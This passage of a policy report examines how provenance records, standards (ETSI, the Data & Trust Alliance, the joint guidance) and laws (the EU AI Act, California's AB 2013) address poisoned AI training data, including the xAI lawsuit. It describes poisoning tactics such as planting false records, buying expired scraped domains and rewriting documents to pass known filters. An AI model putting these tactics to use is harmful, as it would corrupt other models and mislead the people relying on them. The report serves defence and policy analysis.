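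The wording also gives suppliers a reason not to check their records, because a search might find a problem that stops a hospital from signing when it otherwise could. Even an honest search could easily miss the false ones. If the hospital read 1,000 records chosen at random from a million, it would have a 78% chance of missing all 250 false ones. It would have to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the reader recognises a false record on sight.

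The certificate still stops a supplier from knowingly passing on data that somebody has warned it about, and it gives the buyer a written promise to enforce, which Mango Markets did not have. It would be more useful if "known" included anything on a public list of compromised sources, because suppliers would then have to check the list.

The agencies ask more of curators of public datasets, who should be able to certify that a dataset contains "no malicious or inaccurate material" when they publish it. That wording covers undiscovered poison, but the agencies add "to the best of their ability", so curators promise only their best effort.

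Later in the document, the agencies make a better suggestion, that curators and model developers should ideally describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. MediModels could ask an independent tester to plant 100 false records in a copy of the hospital's data and count how many the hospital's checks catch. If the checks caught 90, MediModels would learn much more than it could from a signature, though only about false records like the planted ones.

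### What a provenance record should contain

The European standards organisation ETSI adopted the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. It requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it. It recommends that the documentation include at least the source, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date and time of collection.

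ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers record the two details most useful for tracing poison: the address of each web page in their training data and the time they collected it. People will probably discover poison only after training, if at all, and a developer will then want to know whether the poisoned page is in its data. The address and time would often answer that for Wikipedia, which keeps every version of an article. For an ordinary website, the developer might also need a hash or a stored copy to know what the page contained that day. ETSI requires hashes for model components that a developer shares with others, but not for training documents.

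The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, wrote its standard with a different purpose. Its members wanted to decide quickly whether they could use a dataset. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco, lists the eight areas it covers:

- where the data originated
- what has happened to it since
- legal rights to use it
- privacy and protection
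- when someone generated it
- the type of data and how someone generated it
- intended use
- restrictions on use

Version 1.0.0 divides these into 22 fields, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of an open-source project that demonstrates the standard. Eight fields describe the source, six the provenance and eight the use. The CDP Institute says the record must name the legal entity responsible for creating the data, even if a different organisation issues the dataset. So if a broker sold BigHospital's records, MediModels would still see the hospital's name.

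| | Joint guidance | ETSI standard | Data & Trust Alliance standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record describes | Each item and each later change | Sources of training data, ideally down to the page | A whole dataset |
| Time | Order of changes | Date and time of collection (recommended) | Dates of creation and issue |
| Hashes | Recommended for all raw data in a public list | Required only for shared model components | Not among the baseline fields Bobbitt lists |
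| Question it answers best | Has anyone changed this record? | Did we download the poisoned page? | Who is responsible for this dataset, and may we use it? |

The 250 false hospital records could satisfy all three. The agencies quote a warning that signed media credentials do not show whether the content is "true".

### Evidence of adoption

Member countries of the European standards system had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's text as a national standard. Estonia's edition became valid on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own six days later (EVS, 2025; iTeh Standards, 2026). The UK government also plans to align its voluntary code on AI security with the standard, according to Wired-Gov. None of this shows how many developers keep the records that ETSI describes.

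IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes the best-documented trial of the Alliance's standard. IBM asked staff to fill in the standard's fields for several kinds of dataset, and its ethics teams checked the results. IBM, which helped write the standard, reports that reviews of new datasets became faster and that early signs pointed to better data quality. It gives no figures and says that other changes made at the same time also contributed. The trial did not involve poisoned data.

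One of IBM's suggestions shows how hard it is to write a good field. The draft had a field for whether a dataset was anonymised, but filling it in correctly requires knowing several legal definitions. IBM proposed asking for the name of the privacy tool instead, which a reviewer can look up.

OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards, is turning the Alliance's work into a formal specification. *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft for public review until 12 June 2026. Six of the committee's eight voting members had approved the draft, according to the ballot thread *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). All six worked for Cisco, IBM or Blue Street Data. Microsoft also has a co-chair on the committee.

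OASIS says that Hugging Face's model cards, the pages that describe the models it hosts, now incorporate the Alliance's framework. This could show the framework's fields to many developers, but the developers would still have to fill them in. In a 2023 audit, the Data Provenance Initiative found that most fine-tuning datasets had no licence listed on Hugging Face, although the site had a place for one.

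### EU duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act comes closer than these standards to imposing a legal duty to verify data. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to have suitable data-management practices, which must cover where the data came from and how they collected it. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and cybersecurity, including measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

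These articles cover the quality of the data as well as the paperwork, so MediModels could not satisfy them just by naming BigHospital as its source. But the qualifications leave a lot of room for judgement. The Act sets no numerical limit on false records and no minimum standard for poison detectors, and it does not require cryptographic proof of origin.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU rules already regulate. Diagnostic software sold as a medical device would probably fall into the later group.

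### Public summaries in the EU and California

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Their developers must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main types of source and the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains.

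If an attacker spread 250 documents over 250 small sites, such a list might include none of those sites. It would name only the platform if the attacker posted the documents on a large one.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address at least twelve topics. In the statute, these are:

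- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, in general ranges
- the types of data points
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
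- when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

A developer can answer all of these questions truthfully about a poisoned dataset. The developer must say whether it cleaned the data but doesn't have to show that the cleaning worked. The table separates the duty to record or disclose from any duty to check.

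| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer records or discloses | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Voluntary | Signed history of the data | Advises checks for malicious and inaccurate material |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it | Source and method of collection for public data | Data and inputs, with no set success rate |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Not yet in force for high-risk systems | Origin of the data and how the provider collected it | Errors, as far as possible, and poisoning, where appropriate |
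| AI Act, public summary | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Main sources of training content | Nothing under this duty |
| AB 2013 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Summary covering twelve topics | Nothing |

### What an outsider can learn from published summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five EU training-data summaries, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for SmolLM, and Microsoft's for Phi failed. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks in every category. As of March 2026, they had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

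Five summaries are too few to support broad conclusions about the industry, and developers who already work in the open are likely to do best. The grades measure how complete and detailed a summary is, but checking whether it is true would require comparing it with the training data.

The Californian summaries have similar limits. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot Grok on one of her drawings. A summary might tell her the name of a dataset and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

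Someone investigating poisoned data would have the same problem. Suppose an attacker bought an expired domain in March and served false pages from it until May. If the developer reports in its summary that collection ended in January, the investigator can rule the attack out. If the developer names a public dataset, she can search it for the domain. But if the developer discloses only that it collects public web pages and is still doing so, she has nothing to search. Even when she finds the domain in a public dataset, she can't tell whether the developer's filters removed its pages before training.

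Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, support AB 2013 with the example of researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset. This example is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect data but a weaker one for the summaries the law requires, because the researchers found the material by examining the dataset itself.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

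On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first requests for information later that month, but sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

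One set of requests for information went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. More companies may lack a summary, since this figure excludes any that were still in talks. Such requests are an early step before formal proceedings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but about safety incidents.

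xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's AI data disclosure law, three days before it took effect. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company claims that the law forces it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports his finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

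xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's argument and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later they had still not published a decision.

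### Trade secrets, cost and help to attackers

xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the lawsuit. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a campaign group that supports the law, objects that xAI got much of this material from other people. That is only a partial answer. Rivals can scrape the same web pages, but a developer may have spent a lot of money finding out which pages to keep and in what proportions.

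A general summary reveals little of that work, so Whitmer and Rashkovich compare it to the ingredients label on food. The lack of detail also makes it little help in tracing poisoned data. A list of every document would be far more useful to investigators, but it would also be far more useful to competitors.

Developers could avoid much of this conflict by showing the detailed records only to a regulator or an independent auditor. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep certain documentation for the authorities. If that documentation included the web addresses and collection times that ETSI recommends recording, the AI Office could ask every developer whether it had collected a particular poisoned page, without making any developer's records public.

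Keeping provenance records is practical even for large datasets. An address, a time and a hash take up roughly 150 bytes, so records for a billion documents would need about 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Small open-source teams have also managed to publish summaries. Verification takes far more labour. At one minute per document, people would need more than 8,000 working years to read a billion documents, and they would still miss poison that looks like normal text. This may be one reason lawmakers have mostly required disclosure rather than verification.

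Disclosure could also help attackers, who could use a list of scraped domains to choose which sites to buy or edit. Carlini and colleagues used published lists to find expired domains that were for sale. The danger is greatest while the developer is still collecting data. A domain's new owner can't change copies the developer has already stored, so publishing the list after collection ends could reduce the risk. Hiding the list would not protect obvious targets such as Wikipedia, because any attacker can guess that developers train on them.

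Disclosing the details of filters needs more care, because an attacker who knows the exact rule can rewrite a document until it passes before submitting anything. Developers could publish how much planted poison their filters catch and show the rules only to an auditor.
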